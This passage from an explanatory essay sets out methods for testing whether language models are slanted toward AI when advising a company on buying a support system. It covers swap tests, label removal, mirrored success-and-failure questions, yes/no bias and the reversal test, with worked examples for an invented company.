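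Guey and colleagues call this a preference, not a bias. Equal-employment law provides a neutral standard for their questions about gender and age, but there is no comparable standard for treating AI-assisted and human-only hiring as equally good. The comparison is also somewhat uneven because "AI-assisted" hiring still involves people, who could ignore the AI when it is wrong. The same models also favored remote work and the four-day week, so their preference for AI may partly reflect a broader preference for newer ways of working.

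### What hiring experiments teach

Economists have faced similar problems in experiments on discrimination. Researchers send employers pairs of fictitious applications with the same qualifications but names that suggest different races, and compare how many replies each set of names gets. In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark (2012) explains a criticism of these experiments that James Heckman and Peter Siegelman made in 1993.

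An employer's decision depends partly on what the application leaves out. The gap between two matched applicants is therefore

gap = taste + difference in what the employer assumes about the rest

American law doesn't allow employers to act on assumptions about race or sex, so both parts count as discrimination, and the experiment only has to measure their sum. But an adviser on software is supposed to use what it knows about each technology. If AI systems usually answer more questions than conventional ones, the adviser is right to assume that this one will too.

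Heckman and Siegelman's deeper objection applies even when the employer assumes that both groups are equally good on average. Employers call applicants who seem likely to meet a standard, and that likelihood depends on how widely a group's results vary as well as on their average. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman 1998) concludes that paired tests can show discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists.

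"Will it pay for itself?" also asks whether a result will clear a bar. Suppose AI and conventional systems have the same average net gain at any given company, but AI results vary twice as much, with a standard deviation of $100,000 instead of $50,000. If the results follow a bell curve, an adviser with accurate beliefs and no taste for AI would give these chances:

| Average net gain from either system | Chance that the AI system pays for itself | Chance that the conventional system does | Gap |
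|---|---|---|---|
| −$50,000 | 31% | 16% | +15 points |
| $0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| +$50,000 | 69% | 84% | −15 points |

A swap test would make this neutral adviser look slanted toward AI at weak companies and against it at strong ones. It could also miss a real slant. An adviser who added $50,000 to every AI system's expected gain out of enthusiasm would give both systems an 84% chance at the strong company, so the swap would show no gap.

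Neumark proposes varying the applicants' qualifications. Here, that means varying the strength of the company's case. In the table, raising the average gain from zero to $50,000 moves the conventional system up by one standard deviation but the AI system by only half of one, so the adviser must expect AI results to vary twice as much as the conventional system's. The enthusiastic adviser's estimates for AI would be 50%, 69% and 84%. They rise at the same rate as the neutral adviser's but start higher, and a researcher could work out the extra $50,000 from that difference.

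The remedy assumes that a given improvement in the company's case helps both technologies equally. That may be wrong, because an extra 1,000 questions a month might help an AI system much more than a conventional one. Neumark suggests checking the assumption with several characteristics, such as the number of questions, staff wages and the quality of the help pages. If the technologies differ only in the spread of their results, every characteristic should have half as much effect on the AI system's score as on the conventional system's, measured in standard deviations.

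Real data can be hard to interpret even with this method. In an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with black-sounding names. Employers may have seen the black applicants' abilities as more variable, or may have given them less credit for the same qualifications.

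### Which technology should replace AI?

The choice of substitute determines what a swap tests. For the invented company, these are some of the options:

| Substitute for the AI support system | Lean that a gap might reveal | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional support software | Toward AI over other software | AI can handle questions nobody planned for, but may invent answers |
| An outside call centre | Toward owning technology over paying for a service | The company pays monthly fees instead of a large sum at the start |
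| More support staff | Toward machines over people | Wages continue, and staff can do other work |
| Warehouse robots | Toward advanced technology in general | The robots do a different job, and many contain AI |
| A blockchain system for customer records | Toward whatever is fashionable | Blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, solves few support problems |

Conventional software is the best substitute for testing slant toward AI, because it does the same job for the same department and can cost the same. The other substitutes can help explain a gap. If the model gave AI, robots and blockchain 75% each and conventional software 65%, it would seem to favor advanced technology in general.

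Blockchain is a useful substitute because AI enthusiasts and sceptics would probably agree that the model's estimate was too high if it gave blockchain a 75% chance of paying for itself in customer support. A large gap between the two estimates in AI's favor would tell us almost nothing, since AI is plainly better suited to answering customers.

Hiring involves considerations besides money. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had people and 21 models act as managers assigning tasks to an AI or a human worker. They told each manager how accurate both workers would be and how much the human would enjoy the task. For people, about 35 points of enjoyment (on a scale up to 100) made up for 10 points of accuracy. Most models also gave up some accuracy for enjoyment, but the amount varied widely between models.

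Collins and colleagues also found that most models gave enjoyment more weight than people did when the stakes were low and less weight when they were high. A model might therefore recommend new staff over AI for a small purchase and AI over new staff for a large one, even if its assessment of what AI can do stayed the same. The form of the question matters too. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models can rate human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms and still bet on the algorithms, a conflict the next section discusses.

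A researcher who compares AI with conventional software still has to decide what to call the software. "Conventional" and "traditional" can sound outdated, so the adjective might cause part of the 10-point gap. Leaving it out doesn't solve this, because a model may assume that any new support system in 2026 contains AI. Research on people faces the same problem. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) notes that studies of automated decisions have used all these names, sometimes within a single paper, and proposes that the name affects how people judge the system.

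### Removing the label

A researcher can avoid naming the technology by describing what it does. The question might say that the system answers 60% of customers' questions without help, gets 3% of those answers wrong, costs $200,000 and takes three months to install. The researcher then asks the question three times, once with no label, once calling the system "AI" and once calling it "conventional software".

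Suppose the estimates are 70% without a label, 75% with "AI" and 65% with "conventional". Half of the 10-point gap between the labels would come from a bonus for AI and half from a penalty for conventional software. If the unlabelled system also got 75%, the whole gap would come from the penalty, or the model might have guessed that the unlabelled system was AI.

Labels can have large effects even when they carry no useful information. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test in which models judged pairs of summaries. The same language model had written both summaries, but the researchers labelled one "LLM" (large language model) and the other "TradML", as if it came from traditional machine learning. Adding the labels shifted 29% to 51% of the probability toward the verdict the labels favored, depending on the model.

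The effect doesn't always help AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a study in which models preferred answers labelled as written by a human or an expert to answers labelled as written by a language model. The models' explanations didn't mention the labels, so asking the invented company's model why it prefers AI may not reveal the reason.

Label-free descriptions have limits too. Saying that a system can discuss an unusual complaint in 40 languages still identifies it as AI. A label can also provide information about things the description leaves out, such as legal risks or how quickly the product will improve. The more of these the researcher specifies, the less the label should matter, and the harder it is to justify any gap that remains. But if the description specified everything, including the savings, the model would have nothing left to forecast.

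### What the 10-point gap proves

Suppose the gap between 75% and 65% holds up across many wordings and exceeds the effect of paraphrasing. The model then really does expect more from the AI system. Whether that is slant depends on how much better AI really is:

slant toward AI = model's gap − true gap

| True chance for AI | True chance for conventional | Signed error for AI | Signed error for conventional | Slant toward AI |
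|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| 60% | 50% | +15 | +15 | 0 points |
| 65% | 65% | +10 | 0 | +10 points |
| 60% | 65% | +15 | 0 | +15 points |
| 85% | 65% | −10 | 0 | −10 points |

The swap makes the critic's task easier, because the critic needs to know only the difference between the two true chances. Trabelsi and colleagues used their 2.66% this way. But there is no official record of how much more often AI support systems succeed than conventional ones.

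Without such a record, critics could still agree on a range of justified gaps. Suppose the most enthusiastic informed person thinks AI deserves 20 points more than conventional software, and the most sceptical thinks it deserves 5 points less. The model's gap of 10 points is inside that range, so its slant could be anywhere from −10 to +15 points. Both would consider a gap of 40 points slanted. They would still disagree about a gap of zero, which the sceptic would see as a slant of 5 points toward AI and the enthusiast as a slant of 20 points against it.

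Advice can be bad even when the gap is the right size. In the table's second row, the model correctly rates AI 10 points above conventional software, but it is 15 points too optimistic about both. If the company would gain $80,000 from success and lose $150,000 from failure, as in the earlier example, it needs at least a 65% chance of success to break even on average. The true chances are 60% for AI and 50% for conventional software, so the company should buy neither.

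## Can slant be tested without knowing whether AI pays off?

Slant can be partly tested without knowing whether AI pays off. A researcher who supplies all the evidence knows which recommendation is right, so a model that leans toward AI will make mistakes the researcher can detect. When the evidence is incomplete, a researcher can still check whether the model's answers are consistent with one another, but a perfectly consistent model may still overrate AI.

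### A bet with a right answer

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* describes experiments in which models chose between a human expert and an algorithm after seeing how well each had done. One prompt listed ten predictions about heart disease by a cardiologist, ten by an algorithm, and the patients' outcomes. The model then had to bet $100 on one of the two to get the next patient right. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The algorithm was better in half the trials and the human in the other half, so a neutral model should pick the better predictor equally often in both halves.

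The researchers first ran the experiments in mid-2024 and repeated them in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their regressions imply these chances of a correct bet on a typical task:

| Models | When the algorithm is better | When the human is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, larger | Over 99% | 96% |
| 2026, smaller | 98% | 93% |
| 2024, larger | 97% | 68% |
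| 2024, smaller | 78% | 31% |

The newer models were slightly better at recognizing a good algorithm than a good human, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The older models leaned heavily toward the algorithm, and the smaller ones among them usually bet on it even when the human was far more accurate. When the researchers labelled both predictors as algorithms, the models had no consistent preference, so the layout of the prompt probably didn't cause the lean.

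Simple rules have often beaten clinicians, which could give an adviser some reason to expect more from algorithms, but not enough to justify these bets. Someone with no prior opinion who saw nine correct predictions from one source and five from the other would put the chance that the second was really better at about 3%.

The researchers also asked for trust ratings on 27 tasks, without showing any track record. In 2024, all eight models rated human experts higher than algorithms, by an average of 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale, although most of them bet on the algorithm more often than on the expert. In 2026, the average ratings were close to equal, and all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than not. A lean can therefore depend on the kind of question and change direction within two years. Trust ratings are a poor guide to people's behavior too. *People prefer AI to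 human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found none of the usual distrust of algorithms. Participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy than human ones, but the kind of adviser made no difference to what they donated.

Whether a source is called an expert may influence a model more than whether it is human. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that nine experts, nine friends or nine other language models had all given the same answer, which was wrong half the time. On reading comprehension, the models followed a wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it came from experts and 16% when it came from other models. Friends had about as much influence as other models. When one friend and one language model disagreed, the tested models that changed their answer mostly moved toward the language model.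 So a test that compares "a cardiologist" with "an algorithm" changes the source's apparent expertise as well as whether it is human.

Labels don't always affect judgments. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) asked 505 people and three models to judge comments containing logical fallacies. People were more easily fooled when a comment was labeled as human-written, while the models' judgments stayed fairly stable.

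### Where the company's advice should change

A researcher could build the same kind of test for the invented company. The prompt could describe a support system that costs $200,000, has no running costs and brings no benefit except a fixed monthly saving. The system pays for itself within two years if it saves at least $8,333 a month ($200,000/24). The researcher can check an answer against that figure without knowing how often AI systems pay off.

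As in the outcome test, the researcher can then vary the saving to find the model's cut-off for an AI system and for a conventional one. Suppose the model recommends the AI system from $7,500 a month but the conventional system only from $8,333. It then recommends AI even at a loss of up to $20,000 over two years, but recommends the conventional system only if it at least breaks even. This would be a taste for AI in the sense used earlier, because the prompt specifies the savings the model should assume.

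But clear evidence leaves little room for slant. The newer models rarely erred when comparing 90% accuracy with 50%, but a manager's evidence is seldom so clear. She may have a supplier's forecast, one disappointing trial and a competitor's success story. A model could do the arithmetic perfectly when the prompt states the savings and still overestimate them when it has to work them out itself.

### Asking about success and failure

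When nobody knows the right answer, a researcher can use mirrored questions, which ask separately for the chance that a plan will succeed and the chance that it will fail. The two should sum to 100%. Suppose the company's model gives the AI system a 75% chance of paying for itself within two years and, in a separate conversation, a 35% chance of not doing so. Someone who treated these as fair odds would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the system succeeds and $35 for a ticket worth $100 if it fails, spending $110 to receive exactly $100.

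Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models this way on 60 short scenarios, such as a clothing store considering whether to sell online. They scored each pair of answers with this formula:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the answer about failure. For the company's AI system, that is 65%, so the Skew is 75 − 65, or +10.

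Cho and Koshiyama classify fourteen models as optimistic, with average Skew from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash), and the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), as pessimistic. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism lowered its average estimate by only 3.6 points and did not reverse its tilt. Adding one sentence about the scenario had a much larger effect. In two models, good news raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and bad news lowered them by 7 to 10.

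The tilt disappeared when the prompt stated the probability. On 15 such questions, including one about a graduate program that admits 25% of applicants, every model repeated the stated figure. The company could probably reduce the inconsistency by including a base rate in its question. But the model might then just repeat that rate, so a badly chosen reference class would produce a consistent answer that was just as wrong.

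Post-training seems to affect the tilt. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after this stage. Skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four from Meta's Llama family. One Qwen model went from −12.4 to −21.4, so the drop didn't always bring Skew closer to zero. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's training rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more, but they haven't tested this. Before post-training, some Llama models also often failed to answer in the required format, which makes the size of their shifts less certain.

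### The same tilt for both systems

To find out whether a tilt is specific to AI, we need the same pair of questions about something else. Here are the model's answers for the company's two options:

| System | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Success implied by the failure answer | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI support system | 75% | 35% | 65% | +10 |
| Conventional support system | 65% | 45% | 55% | +10 |

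In Cho and Koshiyama's terms, the model is equally optimistic about both systems. A critic who tested only the AI system would have mistaken this general optimism for enthusiasm about AI. If the model had instead given the AI system a 45% chance of failure, its Skew would have been +20, with 10 of those points specific to AI.

However, equal skews don't rule out a slant toward AI. The model gives AI a chance of success 10 points higher than conventional software, whether we use its answers about success (75% and 65%) or the chances of success implied by its answers about failure (65% and 55%). The swap test showed the same gap, and mirrored questions can't show whether the AI system's higher rating is justified.

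One company is also too small a sample. In OptimismBench, the standard deviation of a model's Skew across scenarios was typically 6 to 12 points. With a standard deviation of 10, a researcher would need about 63 scenarios for each technology to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in Skew. Testing those scenarios is much easier than following more than 300 purchases for two years.

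### Is a positive Skew really optimism?

The formula is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it treats success and failure identically. A model that gave the AI system a 35% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure would also have a Skew of +10, even though both answers imply that the purchase will probably fail. In one of Cho and Koshiyama's examples, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing. Its Skew of −8 counts as pessimistic, although both answers imply that the student will probably pass.

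A positive Skew therefore means that a model gives higher chances to whichever outcome the question names. To see how hopeful a model is overall, we can average its direct estimate of success with the one implied by its answer about failure. Cho and Koshiyama published the necessary figures for six models, from a smaller pilot run:

| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Skew | Success, averaged over both questions |
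|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

The Skews are almost 21 points apart, but the averages in the last column differ by only about five. Gemini Pro 3.1, which the benchmark classifies as optimistic, gave success a slightly lower probability overall than Sonnet 4.6, which it classifies as pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama recognize part of the problem when they note that GPT-5.4-mini rates both outcomes too high and describe this as joint inflation, not optimism.

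The benchmark's label still makes some practical sense. A company usually asks whether a system will pay for itself, not whether it will fail, so a model that inflates its estimate of whichever outcome it is asked about will mostly inflate success. In the invented case, asking about success adds 5 points to each system's average. The company could remove that effect by asking both questions and averaging, which would give 70% for the AI system and 60% for the conventional one.

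A model's recommendations can follow a different pattern from its forecasts. In a pilot with ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. For six of the seven, the two ratings summed to less than 100 on average, and GPT-5.4's summed to about 63. Cho and Koshiyama interpret the low sums as caution about acting, but lukewarm ratings of both options would also produce them. Some of the options also weren't exact opposites. In one pair, a council could approve bike lanes as planned or study them further, and someone who wanted to reject the plan outright could reasonably rate both low.

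### The pull of "yes" and "no"

"Should we buy it?" is a yes-or-no question, and models can favor "yes" or "no" regardless of what the answer means. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave models and people the same dilemmas in different wordings. The models tended to answer "no" and to favor inaction. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot but not in the version without that training.

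Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on legal texts. In English, asking "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" produced more "no" answers than a neutral question did. Asking "Do you disagree?" also produced more "no" answers in four of the five models, even though "no" then meant the opposite. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

These are older models, and newer ones don't all lean toward "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 1.35 million answers from ten models and separated the effect of the word from the effects of its position and meaning. Scores ran from −1 to +1, with zero meaning no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, strongly favored the word "no" (−0.70). GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no preference for either word, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral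 labels such as A and B, GPT-5.6 Luna still tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42). It leaned toward approving of an action when asked whether it approved, and toward opposing the same action when asked whether it opposed it.

GPT-5.4-mini had a weaker form of the same tendency (+0.22). In OptimismBench, it also gave both success and failure an average chance above 50%, so its "optimism" may partly be a tendency to affirm whatever the question asks about. Moral dilemmas and forecasts are different tasks, though, and nobody has directly tested whether the two results are linked.

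When the company asks whether to buy an AI system, a model's tendency to answer "no" could hide a lean toward AI, and a tendency to answer "yes" could look like one. A researcher can ask both "Should the company buy the system?" and "Should the company turn the system down?", then do the same for conventional software. A tendency that affects both technologies equally will cancel out in the comparison. The model can also answer in its own words while a second model records the decision. Huang found that two models used as recorders agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored, and that the results were close to those from graded ratings.

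### Asking about removal as well as adoption

A model may also advise against AI simply because the company doesn't have it yet. The Waterloo study found such a lean toward existing plans. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to look for it, using the example of technologies that might raise human intelligence. They suggest asking anyone who thinks raising intelligence would have bad consequences whether lowering it would too. A person who opposes both is implying that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few levels can be, so the person should explain why this one is.

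Suppose AI already answers 30% of the invented company's support questions. A researcher could ask the model about changing that share in each direction:

| Raise it to 40%? | Lower it to 20%? | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | More AI would help, or the model is slanted toward AI |
| No | Yes | Less AI would help, or the model is slanted against AI |
| No | No | 30% is about right, change is costly, or the model favors the status quo or the word "no" |
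| Yes | Yes | The model favors change or the word "yes" |

A model that always recommends more AI passes the reversal test, since it never opposes both adding AI and removing it. But the test can identify advice that favors the status quo, such as telling companies without AI not to buy it and companies with AI not to remove it. A critic who saw only the first answer might wrongly conclude that the model was slanted against AI.

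Bostrom and Ord accept that opposing both changes can be reasonable. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement because switching would be expensive, even if the metric system is better. Likewise, if the AI system costs $200,000 and would save $150,000 over two years, the company shouldn't buy it. But a company that has already paid for the system shouldn't remove it, because it would lose the savings without getting the $200,000 back. Risk can also justify keeping things as they are when a change could do a little good or a lot of harm.

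They therefore add a second test, in which the change will happen unless somebody prevents it. In their example, people have received a treatment that raises intelligence just enough to offset a poison in the water. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave them more intelligent than before. Someone who opposed raising intelligence should explain why it would be wrong to add more poison. For the company, a researcher could describe an AI feature that the supplier includes free in its software. The feature starts off in one version and on in the other, and the manager can change the setting with one click in both. Switching now takes the same effort and money in either direction, so a neutral model should recommend the same setting in both versions.

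The test works best for small changes to something that can move in both directions. A company with no AI can't use less, so it isn't a suspicious coincidence if zero is the best amount for it. Going from no AI to a $200,000 system is also a large change, and Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less decisive for large changes.

### Consistently wrong

The main objection to all these checks is that an adviser can be consistent and still be wrong. If the model gave the AI system a 75% chance of success and a 25% chance of failure, the model's Skew would be zero. But if the true chance of success were 35%, the model would still be 40 points too optimistic.

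We can work out exactly how much the mirrored answers prove. Let *s* be the model's estimate of success, *f* its estimate of failure and *q* the true chance of success, all in percent. Adding the signed errors of the two estimates gives

(s − q) + (f − (100 − q)) = s + f − 100 = Skew

The unknown *q* cancels out when the two errors are added. For the company's AI system, the errors sum to +10, so at least one estimate is at least 5 points too high, whatever *q* is. A Skew of zero means only that the two errors are equal and opposite. If the real success rate in OptimismBench's scenarios were 35%, all six models in the table above would be 11 to 16 points too optimistic, including the one the benchmark classifies as pessimistic.

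This is a serious weakness for detecting hype. A model trained on thousands of exaggerated success stories might give AI projects an 85% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, and it would pass every time. The test with supplied savings would miss the same mistake, because the prompt replaces the model's own estimate of what AI saves with the researcher's figure. These designs can reveal a preference for AI, or an inconsistency that is worse for AI than for other technologies. Detecting estimates that are consistent but wrong still requires evidence about how AI projects turn out.

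The scenarios are also artificial. Cho and Koshiyama deliberately left out dates, named organizations and market conditions, and they replaced scenarios on which the models agreed too closely. The prompts required a single number and one or two sentences of reasoning. A real manager would describe her own company, mention what the supplier promised and ask follow-up questions, and a single sentence of good or bad news can shift an estimate by more than most models' whole tilt. The benchmark's ten business topics include franchising and packaging but not AI, so it can't show whether models are more inconsistent about AI projects than about others.
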